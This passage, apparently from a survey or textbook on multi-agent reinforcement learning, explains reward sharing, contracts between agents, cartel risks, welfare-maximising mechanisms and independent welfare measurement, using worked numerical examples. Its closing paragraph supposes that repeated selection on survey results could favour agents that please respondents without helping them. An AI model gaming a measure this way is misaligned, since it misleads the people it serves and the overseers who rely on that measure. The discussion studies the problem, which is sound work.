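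In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) asked whether agents could use the same method to reach targets other than the total of their own rewards. In a two-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Sharing can lead both players to choose levels below one half, or both to choose levels above it, but it can't make one cooperate a lot and the other only a little. That becomes possible if players can also throw away part of their losses instead of passing them on.

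Reward sharing has an effect only when agents' rewards differ, since any mixture of identical rewards is the same reward. It therefore can't correct a flawed total G when every agent already receives G.

Where rewards differ, targets other than the total sometimes work well. Kwon and colleagues gave seven agents in Cleanup a target that combined total reward with equality. These agents collected about as much reward as agents trained on the total and shared it far more equally. They also had the highest average score when paired with unfamiliar partners, possibly because they had learned to take turns. These results come from only three training runs. In the road network, targeting lower carbon emissions reduced them but made commutes longer.

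Agents can also agree to contracts that transfer reward between them. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a transfer rule, which takes effect only if all the others accept. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5, defecting against a cooperator brings −1.5, worse than the −1 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also brings −1.5, better than the −2 from defecting. Both players will therefore cooperate and get −1 instead of −2, so both have a reason to sign.

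Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can see everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible maximises the agents' total reward. They also ran simulations with two, four and eight agents. In one, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars at a merge pays them to let it through. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents matched or beat a single central controller in nearly all the more complex games.

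The proof covers only the case where a single agent proposes contracts. That agent takes the entire gain, and the others end up no better off than without a contract. If several agents can propose, reaching the best total is no longer guaranteed. The designers also wrote the form of each contract by hand, so the agents chose only the size of the payment.

A contract benefits the agents that sign it but may harm others. Suppose the two services agree that each will pay the other 3 for every unit it uses above 3. Each then stays at 3 units and makes 18 instead of 16. This agreement is sensible on a congested cluster, but in a market it is a cartel that lowers total surplus from 64 to 54.

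Including the customers makes it possible for everyone to be better off. If the firms raise output from 8 units to 12, customers gain 72 instead of 32, so they could pay each firm 18 and still keep 36. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies taxes and subsidies that add up to zero and leave no agent worse off than before. It finds that giving one agent priority in the target can make it impossible for anyone to benefit.

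In the market example, suppose the designer gives customers' gains less than half the weight of profits. The target output is then below 8, where total surplus is less than the original 64, so the firms can't fully compensate the customers. The best output that leaves nobody worse off is the original 8, so nobody gains. With equal weights, total surplus rises by 8, which firms and customers can share.

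The designer may not know how large a payment has to be to change an agent's behaviour. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes finding this out by testing payments on the agent while it is still learning, and only then using them to raise welfare. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero over time, provided that the agent learns reasonably well from its rewards. The agent's mistakes during testing could harm people, however.

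### Measuring welfare outside training

All these remedies can leave errors in place, so the designer also needs a measure of welfare that is not part of the agents' reward. For a taxi fleet, this could be a survey of residents, provided it includes people whose requests the fleet turned down. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check in simulation by scoring their agents on features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy. Their general method lost little of its worst-case performance, but a variant that relied on a fixed list of features did worse because the list was incomplete. The variant is still useful for finding which of the listed features would do the most damage if the proxy gave them the wrong weight.

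It helps to raise G in small steps and compare the change in W at each one. Suppose the delivery company starts with 2 units of capacity on speed and 8 on safety.

| Units on speed and safety | Change in G | Change in W |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) to (3, 7) | +0.32 | +0.14 |
| (3, 7) to (4, 6) | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| (4, 6) to (5, 5) | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| (5, 5) to (6, 4) | +0.21 | −0.02 |

The gains in W shrink much faster than the gains in G, so the company has a warning before W starts to fall. But if the company starts with 6 spare units, as in the original example, small steps give no warning before W first drops, by 0.24. Small steps still limit the damage if the company measures W after each step and can undo the last one.

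Small changes in W are also hard to detect. If individual survey answers have a standard deviation of 2, the company needs about 560 responses at each stage for a drop of 0.24 to be twice its standard error. Larger steps need fewer responses but risk more harm.

The measure is reliable only while nobody optimises it. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of its agents and launches the one with the best survey result. Even if all the versions are equally good, the winner's score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. The company can get an unbiased estimate by surveying a new group of people about the winning version. But if it keeps choosing versions by the same questions, it will gradually select agents that do well on those questions, including any that please respondents without helping them.
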